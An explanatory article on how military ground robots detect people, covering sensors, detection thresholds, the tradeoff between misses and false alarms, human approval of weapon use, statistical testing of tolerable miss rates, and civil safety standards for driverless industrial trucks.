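# Human detection by military ground robots, and how reliable it must be before the robot may act

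## What it means for a robot to detect a person

A military ground robot is a land vehicle, or more rarely a legged machine, with no one aboard. Official documents call it an unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicle. Armies use these robots to carry ammunition and food, bring back wounded soldiers, scout ahead and, in some units, carry a gun. A soldier may drive the robot by remote control, onboard software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. Human detection is the part of the onboard software that reports whether a person is in the sensors' view, so that the robot can stop, steer away, raise an alarm or help aim a weapon.

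A supply robot is driving itself along a farm track towards an infantry platoon. Thirty metres ahead, a long, low shape lies in the grass beside the wheel rut. It may be a log, or it may be one of the platoon's soldiers lying down. Mike McGinty, who runs the British robot maker Digital Concepts Engineering, has said that a line on the ground could be a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile or a person. *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan* (2026), published in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, relayed his remark from Business Insider. It also reported that, according to David Roberts of ARX Robotics, another robot maker, most ground robots in Ukraine still have a remote driver. So for now, a person usually looks at the shape through a camera and decides what it is.

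Armies have long wanted software that can detect people. The US National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described a supply robot, the "Donkey", that would identify people, slow down near known friendly positions, and speed away from people in places where no friendly troops should be. Its response to detecting a person would therefore depend on who was likely to be there.

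### From the sensor to the brake

The data the software receives depends first on the sensor. A colour camera records fine texture in daylight but very little in the dark. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so a warm body stands out against a cool background at night, but less clearly when the sun has warmed the ground to skin temperature. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional outline, day or night, but a pulse that hits a grass stem measures the distance to the stem rather than to the soldier behind it. Radar passes through dust and fog more easily than laser light and detects movement well, but its image is coarse and shows little sign of a person lying still.

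Shape alone is a poor way to identify obstacles in the countryside. The National Research Council described vehicles that judged obstacles by their geometry and swerved around each clump of grass in an open field. Programming the vehicles to ignore low, soft shapes would stop the swerving, but they would then also drive over a person lying in one of the clumps.

The next step is to find the parts of the image that may show a person. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the classic sequence: the software cleans up the image, extracts features such as edges or hot spots, marks candidate regions, and compares each region with stored models of the target. Many current detectors are neural networks, trained on large numbers of labelled images, that do most of this in a single pass. Either way, the output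 is a box around part of the image and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly that part resembles a person.

The score depends on the pictures used in training, which makes the soldier in the grass harder to detect. About 85 per cent of the people in COCO, a public image collection that many developers train on, are upright, according to *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025). In Ono's staged disaster-rescue scene, the best ordinary detector reached an average precision of 53.8 per cent, a mark out of 100 that sums up a detector's hits and false alarms across all its settings. Ono's own camera, which detects clothing by how fabric reflects light at four wavelengths and does not use shape, reached 93.5 per cent. He works for Fujifilm and was testing his own design, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. A camera that detects clothing would presumably also mistake a jacket on a fence post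 for a person.

Shape-based detectors are plausibly less reliable on people who are lying down, because such people look different in two ways. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), which describes a set of orchard recordings from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that a fallen person's outline is wider than it is tall and that grass and weeds cover part of it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street scenes and found that hidden hips, knees and ankles hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body.

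Software then compares the score with a confidence threshold and treats anything that scores above it as a person. If the threshold is 0.5 and the shape in the grass scores 0.4, the rest of the robot operates as if the track were empty.

A camera takes many images a second, and software can link the boxes in successive images into a track. The robot can then ignore a flicker that lasts for one image and keep an estimated position for somebody who drops behind a wall. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) describes a system that detects a person, estimates their position while they are hidden, and, when somebody reappears, compares their appearance with that of the person it was tracking. It was tested partly on footage of soldiers who stay out of sight for long runs of images. The estimated position may be wrong, since the hidden person may have crawled off in another direction, and no track can start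 until the detector has found the person.

A detector's misses tend to occur together, because the same grass covers the same soldier in every image. Taking more images therefore helps less than it would if the misses were independent, in which case a detector that missed a person one time in ten would almost never miss them ten times in a row. The figure that matters in the field is therefore the encounter miss rate, the share of encounters with a person in which the system fails to report them in time to act.

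Whether a robot detects a person in time depends partly on its speed. The Donkey was meant to reach at least 40 kilometres an hour on roads and open ground, or about 11 metres a second. At that speed, it would reach a shape 30 metres ahead in less than three seconds, so detection, braking and any human decision would all have to happen within that time.

### Presence, identity and permission

The software described so far determines only whether a person is present. Who the person is (one of the platoon, an enemy, a farmer) and whether anyone may attack them are separate questions. A vehicle that stops for everybody only needs to detect presence. The Donkey, which speeds away from strangers, also needs some information about who the person is. A weapon needs answers to all three questions, and identifying someone as an enemy soldier does not establish that they may be attacked, since the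 law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

Military sensor specialists divide the task of making out an object into increasingly hard levels. Their terms grew out of John Johnson's work at the US Army's night-vision laboratory in the late 1950s on how well observers could make out objects through image intensifiers. The levels fit vehicles fairly naturally. An observer detects something, classifies it as tracked or wheeled, recognises it as a tank rather than a truck, and identifies it as an American M1 rather than a Soviet-designed T-72. An observer who identifies the model has usually learned the side as well, because armies tend to own different tanks, and the US Army's definitions from about 1992 treated identification as establishing a vehicle's allegiance.

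People do not come in models. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets*, rewrote the ladder for the same Army laboratory with this in mind:

- **Detection** means that something in view might be of military interest, so that the observer looks closer, for instance by zooming in or switching sensors. Several false alarms typically come first.
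- **Classification** separates a human from other animals and from vehicles.
- **Recognition** picks out equipment, posture or a carried object that makes the person of special military interest, such as headgear or something long in both hands.
- **Identification** tells a rifle from a rake or a shovel, or a handgun from a mobile phone, well enough to judge the person armed or potentially a combatant.

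Above these levels, Self and colleagues added one for identifying the exact weapon, the country of a uniform or a particular face. Most importantly for armed robots, the observer does not confirm whose side the person is on at any of these levels. Self and colleagues treated distinguishing combatants from non-combatants as a separate judgement, which requires weighing several observations together with knowledge of the situation. A decision to shoot also depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may open fire.

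Robot makers use "human detection" for what the Army calls classification, which here means telling a human from a dog or a log. This is a stronger claim than the Army's "detection", which only prompts a second look, and a far weaker one than "identification". A procurement officer who reads 95 per cent detection in a brochure therefore cannot infer how well the robot distinguishes a rifle from a rake.

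### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can fail to report a person who is present (a miss, or false negative) or report a person where there is none (a false alarm, or false positive). Detection probability is the share of people present that the detector reports under stated conditions, so it is 100 per cent minus the miss rate.

Moving the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a robot passes a hypothetical 100 people and 1,000 person-sized objects such as logs, stumps and rucksacks. If the threshold is lowered, the robot will usually miss fewer of the people but mistake more of the objects for people.

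| Confidence threshold | People reported | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 94 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 2 |

At the lowest threshold, the robot misses two people and reacts to 150 objects. At the highest, it misses thirty people but hardly ever reacts to a log. Only a better detector or a better sensor reduces both kinds of error at once. The share of reports that are correct also depends on how many people there are relative to objects. If the robot passes the same 1,000 objects but only one person, a threshold of 0.5 still produces twelve false alarms and at most one true report. In areas with very few people, most reports will be wrong even with a good detector.

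Measured miss rates also rise with the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested detectors on 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities. Their best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2 per cent of them with the threshold at zero, 5.6 per cent at 0.25, 8.1 per cent at 0.5 and 10.8 per cent at 0.75. Another, ALFNet, missed 7.2, 34.1, 43.9 and 60.6 per cent at the same settings. Even at zero, the best detector failed to put a good enough box round about 2,300 people, and no change to the threshold can recover them. A threshold of 0.5 means nothing unless the detector is specified, since one detector missed 8 per cent there and another 44. The scoring was strict in counting a badly placed box as a miss, although such a box might be reason enough to brake. The test was easier in other respects, since these were mostly people on their feet in city streets.

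When missing a person is much worse than raising a false alarm, engineers set the detection threshold close to zero. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026), on finding missing people under trees, set it at 0.01 and used a second program, trained to recognize empty forest floor, to discard the many false candidates. Its results cover only people who were at least partly visible in the processed images. That is a reasonable way to test the detector, but a searcher also cares about people the branches hid completely. A reported detection probability should therefore specify which people it covers, at what range, in what light and behind how much cover.

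A receiver operating characteristic curve plots detection probability against false alarms for every possible threshold, and the user picks a point on it to suit the task. Ratches warns that each curve applies only to one algorithm, scene, set of training images and set of test images, and that almost any change in the target or the background can alter the result. Simulation does not solve this problem. Tests he cites found similar detection probabilities on synthetic and real images but very different false-alarm rates, probably because false alarms arise in the background and artificial backgrounds are not cluttered in the way real ones are.

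### What each error costs

Where to put the threshold depends on what the robot does after a report.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the vehicle | Delay; a halted robot is an easier target | The vehicle can crush someone |
| Steer away | The vehicle leaves a known track for a ditch, a mine or another person | The vehicle hits the person, or drives up to an enemy |
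| Raise an alarm | A soldier checks for nothing and, after enough repeats, checks less carefully | An intruder gets through |
| Help aim or fire a weapon | A civilian or a friendly soldier can die | An attacker stays unseen, or a civilian beside the target does |

In war, stopping for every doubtful detection can be dangerous, even for a vehicle among its own troops. UNIAN's *Перша у світі бойова місія без людини*, a Ukrainian news report, describes ground robots as slow machines that mostly cross open ground, with units sometimes losing three or four in a week. A needless halt can also kill a wounded soldier on the cargo bed. And if a robot reliably stops for people, anyone can halt it by standing in front of it. The National Research Council raised a similar problem in 2002, when it asked that an unarmed person should not be able to disable an autonomous vehicle by running up and throwing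 a blanket over its sensors.

"False alarm" means something different when the robot is armed. Firing at a log wastes ammunition, reveals the robot's position and may hit somebody further away. Mistaking a farmer with a rake for an enemy is worse, even though the software correctly detected a person. An armed system therefore needs at least two confidence thresholds, a high one for identifying a target and a very low one for warning that somebody else may be near the line of fire. A single accuracy figure does not show how well the system performs either task.

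### Limits on place and on authority

Since no threshold removes both errors, armies also restrict where a robot may work and what it may do without a person's consent. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (terrain, light, speed, range, who may be nearby) in which a system is approved to work. In one example of a narrow envelope, UNIAN reports that a Ukrainian robot drove almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission without human intervention, on a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand to make a three-dimensional model. An envelope can make up for a weak detector, because misses do little harm if nobody walks on the track. This protection lasts only while the conditions hold, and they can change without warning, for example if a tired soldier lies down beside the track.

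One of the two main ways to limit a robot's authority is to keep a human in the loop, which means the robot may not take the action until a person approves it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this when it tested four robots at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026. The robots handled movement and detection autonomously, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," its technical adviser Jason Gregory says in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian account of the same trial, reports that a robot picked out a suspicious object and stopped, and that the operator studied what it had sent back before ordering a simulated rocket strike. The object was a closed box with a drone inside, which is easier to judge than a person.

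With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. ARX Robotics offers such a system, with one soldier supervising several robots. The National Research Council wanted a fail-safe interrupt or override on any ground robot with lethal weapons. The supervisor has to notice a mistake before it causes harm. At 40 kilometres an hour, that leaves less than three seconds, and the supervisor may be watching a different robot.

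Human approval also catches false detections far better than missed ones. An operator who must approve each shot can see that a reported enemy is a rake and refuse. But if the software scores a soldier beside the track below the threshold, it draws no box on the screen and requests no approval. The operator will find that soldier only by watching the raw picture as closely as a driver would, which is the work the software was meant to take over.

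## How reliable detection must be for a supply vehicle among soldiers

This section uses a fictional example, with invented figures, to work out how good the detector has to be. A driverless vehicle carries water and ammunition along a three-kilometre farm track to an infantry company holding a trench line, and nobody watches its cameras while it drives. The calculation starts from the vehicle's stopping distance and the number of soldiers it is likely to meet.

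### Stopping distance

The vehicle has to detect a soldier while it still has room to stop. It covers some ground in the delay before the brakes take hold, and more while the brakes slow it down. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the rate at which the brakes slow the vehicle, the stopping distance d is

d = vt + v² / 2a

Suppose the delay is half a second and the brakes slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), the vehicle travels 5 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking, 17.5 metres in all. At 5 metres per second, it stops in about 5.6 metres. Halving the speed cuts the total distance by about two-thirds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

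Wet grass that halves the grip of the brakes would increase the stopping distance from 17.5 metres to 30. A slower reaction would also increase it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, allows the pilot of a taxiing aircraft three seconds to react to a warning. If a remote operator took that long to brake the supply vehicle, it would need 42.5 metres to stop from 10 metres a second.

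A detector that first reports a prone soldier at 15 metres is therefore too late for a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second to stop, although a test on single images would count the report as a success. At 5 metres a second, the vehicle would stop with more than nine metres to spare. Detection range also varies a great deal with clothing and light, even for human observers. According to figures in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), train drivers detect a person on the track at about 240 metres, a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres, and either at less than 60 metres at night. Soldiers wear camouflage and often lie down, so the army would have to measure the detector's range on soldiers.

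### The tolerable miss rate

Most soldiers who hear the vehicle coming will step aside. The ones in danger are those who will not move because they are asleep, wounded or deafened by gunfire. Let λ (lambda) be the number of such people the vehicle meets per hour, m the encounter miss rate, and s the chance that every other safeguard fails too. The vehicle then strikes λ × m × s people per hour on average. If the army tolerates at most T people struck per hour, the detector must satisfy

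m ≤ T / (λs)

Suppose T is one in a million per hour. A vehicle that drives 2,000 hours a year would then strike somebody about once in 500 years, and a fleet of a thousand would strike two people a year. Suppose also that soldiers sleep and shelter along the track, so that once every ten hours the vehicle meets someone who will not move (λ = 0.1), and that it has no other safeguard (s = 1). The detector may then miss at most 1 person in 100,000. The best detector in the city-street tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues missed more than 1 in 100, though that figure is for single images.

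The company commander could close the track, so that soldiers sleep elsewhere, keep a stand-off distance from the vehicle, and cross only at a marked point. If this cuts encounters to one in a thousand hours (λ = 0.001), the detector may miss 1 person in 1,000. If the vehicle also has a separate radar that can apply the brakes, and the radar fails one time in a hundred, the camera-based detector may miss 1 person in 10. Together, the restrictions and the radar raise the tolerable miss rate ten-thousandfold without any change to the software, so they can make up for a less reliable detector.

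The substitution depends on conditions that can fail together. After a shelling, wounded soldiers may be lying on the closed track, and λ may jump back to 0.1. With no second safeguard, a vehicle whose detector misses 1 person in 1,000 would then strike wounded soldiers at a hundred times the tolerable rate.

The miss rate m also has to be measured on people who will not move. Most of them are lying down, so a rate measured on soldiers walking about would probably be too low.

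The same problem affects s, the chance that the radar misses a person the camera has already missed. The radar might miss one in a hundred people who are walking but half of the soldiers who are lying still, and those are the soldiers the camera tends to miss. If s is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the camera can miss at most 1 person in 500, instead of 1 in 10.

Railway engineers have faced this problem with obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) judged that a single channel relying on a neural network could not reach the rate they needed. They proposed pairing it with a second channel that uses either conventional image processing or a differently trained network. If either channel reports an obstacle, the system treats the track as blocked, and if both do, it uses the shorter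 of the two distances. They require a statistical test to show that the channels fail independently, rather than assuming this because the designs differ. They calculated that a system with three such pairs could meet its target under certain assumptions. The pairing causes more false alarms, since a mistake by either channel can stop the train.

Their target also shows how much T depends on judgement. Gleirscher and colleagues allow one dangerous miss in ten million hours, partly because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. That reasoning applies poorly to a supply vehicle, where the person at risk is the one the vehicle might hit.

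Pai's aircraft example closely parallels the formula. The system reads "no entry" signs at airports and warns the pilot. Under US aviation guidance, a failure with minor effects may occur once in a thousand flight hours. An earlier safety analysis of the system allotted part of that risk to missed signs, 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes about two signs per flight, so the system may miss 2 signs in 10,000. The failure counts as minor partly because the pilot is also looking out for signs, so the calculation includes this first safeguard in the severity of the failure instead of in a separate s. Without a pilot, a missed sign would presumably be more serious, and the detector would have to be better.

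### How many trials prove a rate

The army still has to find out whether its detector meets the requirement. Suppose testers stage encounters and the detector misses nobody. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be (1 − m)ⁿ, as long as the trials were independent. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need enough trials to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

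n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3/m. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported new operations with no complications. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. The approximation works when n is above 30.

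If each staged encounter takes five minutes, the three versions of the supply vehicle need the following tests.

| Encounters with someone who will not move | Other safeguards | Tolerable miss rate | Clean trials needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | None | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | None | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Fail 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |

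An army could finish the last test, with 29 trials, in an afternoon and the middle one, with 2,995, in about six weeks. The first would take a single test team more than twelve years of working days. These are minimum times, because one miss raises the number of trials needed from 29 to 46, or from 2,995 to about 4,740. If engineers then change the software to correct the miss, the earlier results no longer apply to the detector in use.

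Part of the proof now depends on the closed track and the radar. By the same arithmetic, showing that the track is almost empty takes about 3,000 hours of watching without an encounter. Showing that the radar fails no more than one time in a hundred takes 299 trials without a failure, and these should be cases that the camera missed. This evidence is still far easier to collect than 300,000 staged encounters, and a patrol can gather part of it without the vehicle.

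*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, is the classic study of how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the autonomous cars' death rate to within 20 per cent, if it matched the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

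Most developers have since turned to scenario-based testing, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). They stage dangerous situations on a test ground or in simulation instead of waiting for them to arise on the road. For the supply vehicle, testers might lay a dummy across the wheel rut at dusk, half cover it with grass, and repeat the run at several speeds. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the remaining risk is unknown even after a vehicle has passed every scenario on a list. The list doesn't show how often each situation arises in use. Testers may also spend their effort on faults that would rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which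 more than 60 per cent of software faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

Testers can partly solve this problem by staging rare encounters more often than they occur and correcting the result afterwards. Suppose 1 soldier in 100 on the track lies flat under cover, and testers devote half their trials to such soldiers. If the detector misses a tenth of them, those misses add 0.1 percentage points to the corrected overall miss rate, which uses up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000. But the correction requires a reliable estimate of the share of soldiers who lie under cover, and that share may change from one week to the next.

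The rule of three gives an upper limit on the miss rate, so after 29 clean trials the true rate may well be far below 1 in 10. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. A commander who took 1 in 10 as the actual miss rate might send a crewed truck instead, and expose two soldiers to shellfire to avoid a much smaller risk on the track. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such limits compounds the pessimism, as would happen if the army multiplied its limits for m, λ and s. That pessimism is probably acceptable when approving the vehicle, but a commander choosing between the vehicle and a truck needs a realistic estimate of both risks.

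### Images, encounters and blind spots

Video images of the same soldier are not independent trials, although counting each image as a trial would make the required number much easier to reach. A camera that takes ten images a second collects about 40 images of a soldier between 60 metres away and the 17.5-metre stopping distance, so 75 soldiers would supply 3,000 images.

How many signs Pai's detector misses depends heavily on whether its misses in different images are independent. It examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 10 per cent of single images would miss only about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the target. But a detector with the same miss rate per image could detect nine signs out of ten in every image of them and never detect the tenth, perhaps because a bush covers it. It would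 then miss 10 per cent of signs, 2,000 times as many. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and says that his formula can set a requirement for a detector but cannot verify that a detector meets it.

Whether misses repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives two reasons why sensors might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by falling rain can vary independently from image to image, but errors caused by how the car's surface reflects light recur in every image. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a detector succeeds depends largely on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that two such features, size and cover, were the main difficulties among 148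 missed pedestrians.

Long runs of missed detections cause collisions. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a vehicle approaches a stationary car. Its software stops tracking the car after missing it in nine images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would happen once in 100 trillion attempts if each image had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, but would be normal if dirt on the lens hid the car. In simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions also depended much more on the length of the gaps in detection than on the overall share of images in which the detector succeeded. A vehicle with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short enough.

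A better unit is one encounter with one soldier. Zhao and colleagues accept a trip, a mission or a scenario as a trial if the testers can justify treating the trials as independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each software decision rather than each camera sample, and note that even successive decisions may be linked. Encounters may also be linked if the testers use the same ten volunteers in the same dry field for a month.

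Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify from a clean record, given some chance that the trials were not independent. As the record grew, that confidence rose at first, then levelled off and fell towards zero. This can happen because a very long clean run may come from an excellent detector, or from a mediocre one that has worked the whole time in easy conditions. For the supply vehicle, the next thousand trials are therefore much more useful in another season, with other soldiers and other vegetation, than on the same track.

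They also found that test records need to state what kind of error occurred. An assessor who knows only that the software failed once may regain confidence after a manageable number of further successes. If the record shows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, the same cautious method can require a thousand times as many successes, or no number may be enough. Evidence that errors are rare overall may still leave open the possibility that one kind hardly ever happens, and a single case of that kind then counts heavily against the software. These results depend on extreme, deliberately sceptical assumptions, but they show that a record that lumps together missed soldiers and logs mistaken for soldiers can make a detector look better than a record that separates them would justify.

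A detector may miss some people every time. Suppose 1 per cent of the people on the track adopt a posture it never recognises, such as curling up on one side under a groundsheet. Its encounter miss rate will then be at least 1 per cent, however well it performs on everybody else. It could still meet the requirement of 1 in 10, but its miss rate would be at least ten times what the requirement of 1 in 1,000 allows. Adding more images of standing soldiers to the training data would not help. The army would have to train the detector to recognise the posture, keep such people off the track more reliably, or add a second safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten with people under groundsheets.

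Testing can reveal this weakness only if it includes curled-up soldiers. If 299 encounters are chosen at random from the company's daily life, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one involves a curled-up soldier. A test of 3,000 encounters with volunteers told to stand, walk or lie flat would include none, so it would miss the problem even though its size would make the result look more convincing.

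### When a doubtful shape is a reason to stop

The vehicle also needs a rule for shapes that might or might not be a person. Let p be the probability that a shape is a person, C_hit the cost of striking someone, and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_hit. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop, since the stop is needless only if nobody is there. Stopping is the better choice when p is higher than

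p* = C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

If striking someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, p* is about 0.001. The vehicle should then stop for anything with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a person. For objects with probabilities close to that threshold, it will make about a thousand needless stops for each person it avoids hitting. At 30 seconds each, those stops would take a little over eight hours. If striking someone is only 10 times as bad, p* is about 0.09.

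The probability p that a shape is a soldier depends on how common soldiers are on the track as well as on the detector's score. Suppose the shape in the grass scores 0.4, 1 person-sized shape in 1,000 on this track is a soldier, and soldiers produce such a score twenty times as often as logs do. Then p is about 2 per cent, not 40. At a ratio of 1,000 the vehicle should stop, and at a ratio of 10 it should drive on. On a track where soldiers often sleep, p would be higher for the same score, and the vehicle might have to stop at either ratio.

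A ratio as low as 10 can arise under fire. Suppose the vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier back, and a halt in the open has a one in ten chance of getting him killed. If running over a soldier on the track would kill that soldier, then C_hit is ten times C_stop. Both are risks to a life, so comparing them is meaningful, though unpleasant.

The comparison is harder to defend on a quiet day, when a needless stop wastes half a minute and a hit may kill someone. Many people would object that no number of lost minutes adds up to a death. One reply is that every threshold implies some ratio between the harm of a needless stop and the harm of a hit, even if nobody chose it. A vehicle that stops only when a person is more likely than not to be there treats a needless stop as being as bad as running someone over. If the army refuses to name a ratio, it leaves the choice to whoever set the software's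 default. But this does not mean the army may trade delays against deaths freely. It could treat T as a ceiling that no saving of time can justify exceeding, and use the ratio only to choose among thresholds that stay below the ceiling. That seems better, because a commander in a hurry could then accept more risk only up to a limit set by someone who was not in a hurry.

It also suggests dividing the decisions between an army's safety authority and the commander. The authority could set T, and the range of ratios a commander may use, in advance according to how severe the consequences are, as aviation regulators do with tolerable failure rates. Civil machine standards and US military hazard categories also tie their requirements to severity. The commander could then choose a ratio within that range, knowing whether shells are falling and whether there is a casualty on board, which a software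 developer cannot know. The low ratio meant for combat is much harder to justify where civilians may be present, because a commander can order soldiers to accept a risk but cannot order a farmer who uses the same track to do so.

The vehicle can often slow down instead of choosing immediately between stopping and driving on. If it drops from 10 to 5 metres a second when a doubtful shape appears 30 metres ahead, it loses a few seconds and shortens its stopping distance from 17.5 metres to 5.6. Slowing delays the vehicle less than a full stop, so it is worth doing even when the shape is less likely to be a person. It also gives the camera a closer view before the vehicle has to stop or drive on.

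## Civil standards for machines that stop for people, and the Tempe crash

Civil industry has already had to define "reliable enough" in rules that manufacturers can test a machine against. The most detailed rules cover driverless industrial trucks, the low machines that carry pallets around factories and warehouses. The international standard for these trucks is ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020. Its current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023).

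### Driverless trucks in factories

An industrial truck has to detect people in its path and stop for them. It can do this with a bumper, a pressure-sensitive strip that stops the truck on contact. It can also use a "virtual bumper", a sensor that monitors one or more zones around the truck and makes it stop, slow down or change course when something enters one. Most virtual bumpers are laser scanners mounted close to the floor.

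Engineers test the sensor with two cylinders. In the 2020 edition, an upright cylinder 70 millimetres across and 400 millimetres tall represents a leg, and a horizontal one 200 millimetres across and 600 millimetres long represents a person lying down. The 2023 edition revised the clauses on testing, so a buyer should check the dimensions in that edition.

The cylinders can stand in for people without looking much like them, because a truck with a laser scanner stops for anything solid that rises from the floor inside its protective zone, whether or not it is a person. This rule works very well in a factory, where ISO defines the floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface such as concrete or asphalt. On a farm track, the same rule would halt the supply vehicle at every clump of grass.

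The surface of the test body matters more than its shape. In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) describe a stand on a German farm where they test sensors for agricultural robots. They started with a child-sized dummy from car testing, whose clothes and skin reflect 40 to 60 per cent of near-infrared light, the kind that many laser scanners emit. The 2020 truck standard requires a surface that reflects 2 to 6 per cent, so they dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflected less than 2 per cent. A scanner that passes with the original dummy might detect a worker in black overalls much later, or not at all.

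A truck's speed limit depends on how much room people have to get out of its way. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide by the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the example of a factory aisle. With at least 500 millimetres of clearance on each side, the truck may travel at full speed. If steering around a worker would bring it closer than that to the wall, the site must mark the place as a hazard zone, put up warnings, and limit the truck to 1.2 metres a second. At that speed, a truck with the half-second delay and brakes assumed for the supply vehicle would stop in about 0.8 metres. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) reproduces a zone table from the 2020 edition, in which the speed limit also depends on whether person detection is active.

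The standard also makes assumptions about people. It defines a restricted zone as an enclosed space that keeps out unauthorised persons, and an authorised person as someone the truck's user has designated and trained on the specific hazards. Pilz adds that workers must understand how the trucks behave and what risk remains.

### Performance levels and what they count

A good detector cannot protect people if the scanner or the brakes have broken down. ISO 13849, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function from performance level a to e by how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed, as when a scanner reports a clear path regardless of what is in front of it. If a scanner loses power and this stops the truck, the failure is considered safe.

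| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Minimum level for these truck functions, from Pilz's list |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | |
| b | 3 to 10 | Load handling |
| c | 1 to 3 | Detecting excessive speed |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Detecting people, braking, emergency stop |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | |

Manufacturers find a truck's level by calculating its failure rate, not by running it for ten million hours. The calculation uses the expected life of each component, whether a second channel can take over when the first fails, and the share of faults that self-tests catch. The standard also requires precautions against design and software errors, but the figures in the table are calculated from the equipment.

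At its upper limit, level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. The supply vehicle's tolerable rate of collisions, T, was also one in a million hours, but a level d scanner does not necessarily meet that target, because the performance level covers equipment faults and not people missed by a working scanner. Suppose the scanner never breaks down but overlooks 1 soldier in 100, and that once every ten hours the vehicle meets someone who will not move. With no other safeguard, it will hit somebody about once in 1,000 hours, which is at least a thousand times the rate of equipment faults that level d permits.

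*A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) describes misses of this kind by a sensor that uses body heat to detect people near an industrial robot. Its better method missed people in 17 of the 1,057 images that contained them, or 1.6 per cent. It also reported people in 16 of the 57 images that contained nobody, or 28 per cent. Overall accuracy was still 97 per cent because almost all the images contained people. The misses did not come from broken parts, so even ten times as many would not change the performance level of such a sensor.

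Factory scanners mostly avoid this problem because they only have to measure the distance to something solid. The problem becomes serious when a machine has to distinguish people from their surroundings, as it must in grass.

### Hazards without a fault

Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, likewise argue that a farm robot's sensor can satisfy ISO 13849 and still be unfit to perceive people outdoors. Their test stand runs 15 sensor systems from eight manufacturers day and night in all weathers. It moves a dummy through the area a sensor is supposed to cover, records every six milliseconds whether the sensor detects anything, and maps where the sensor responds.

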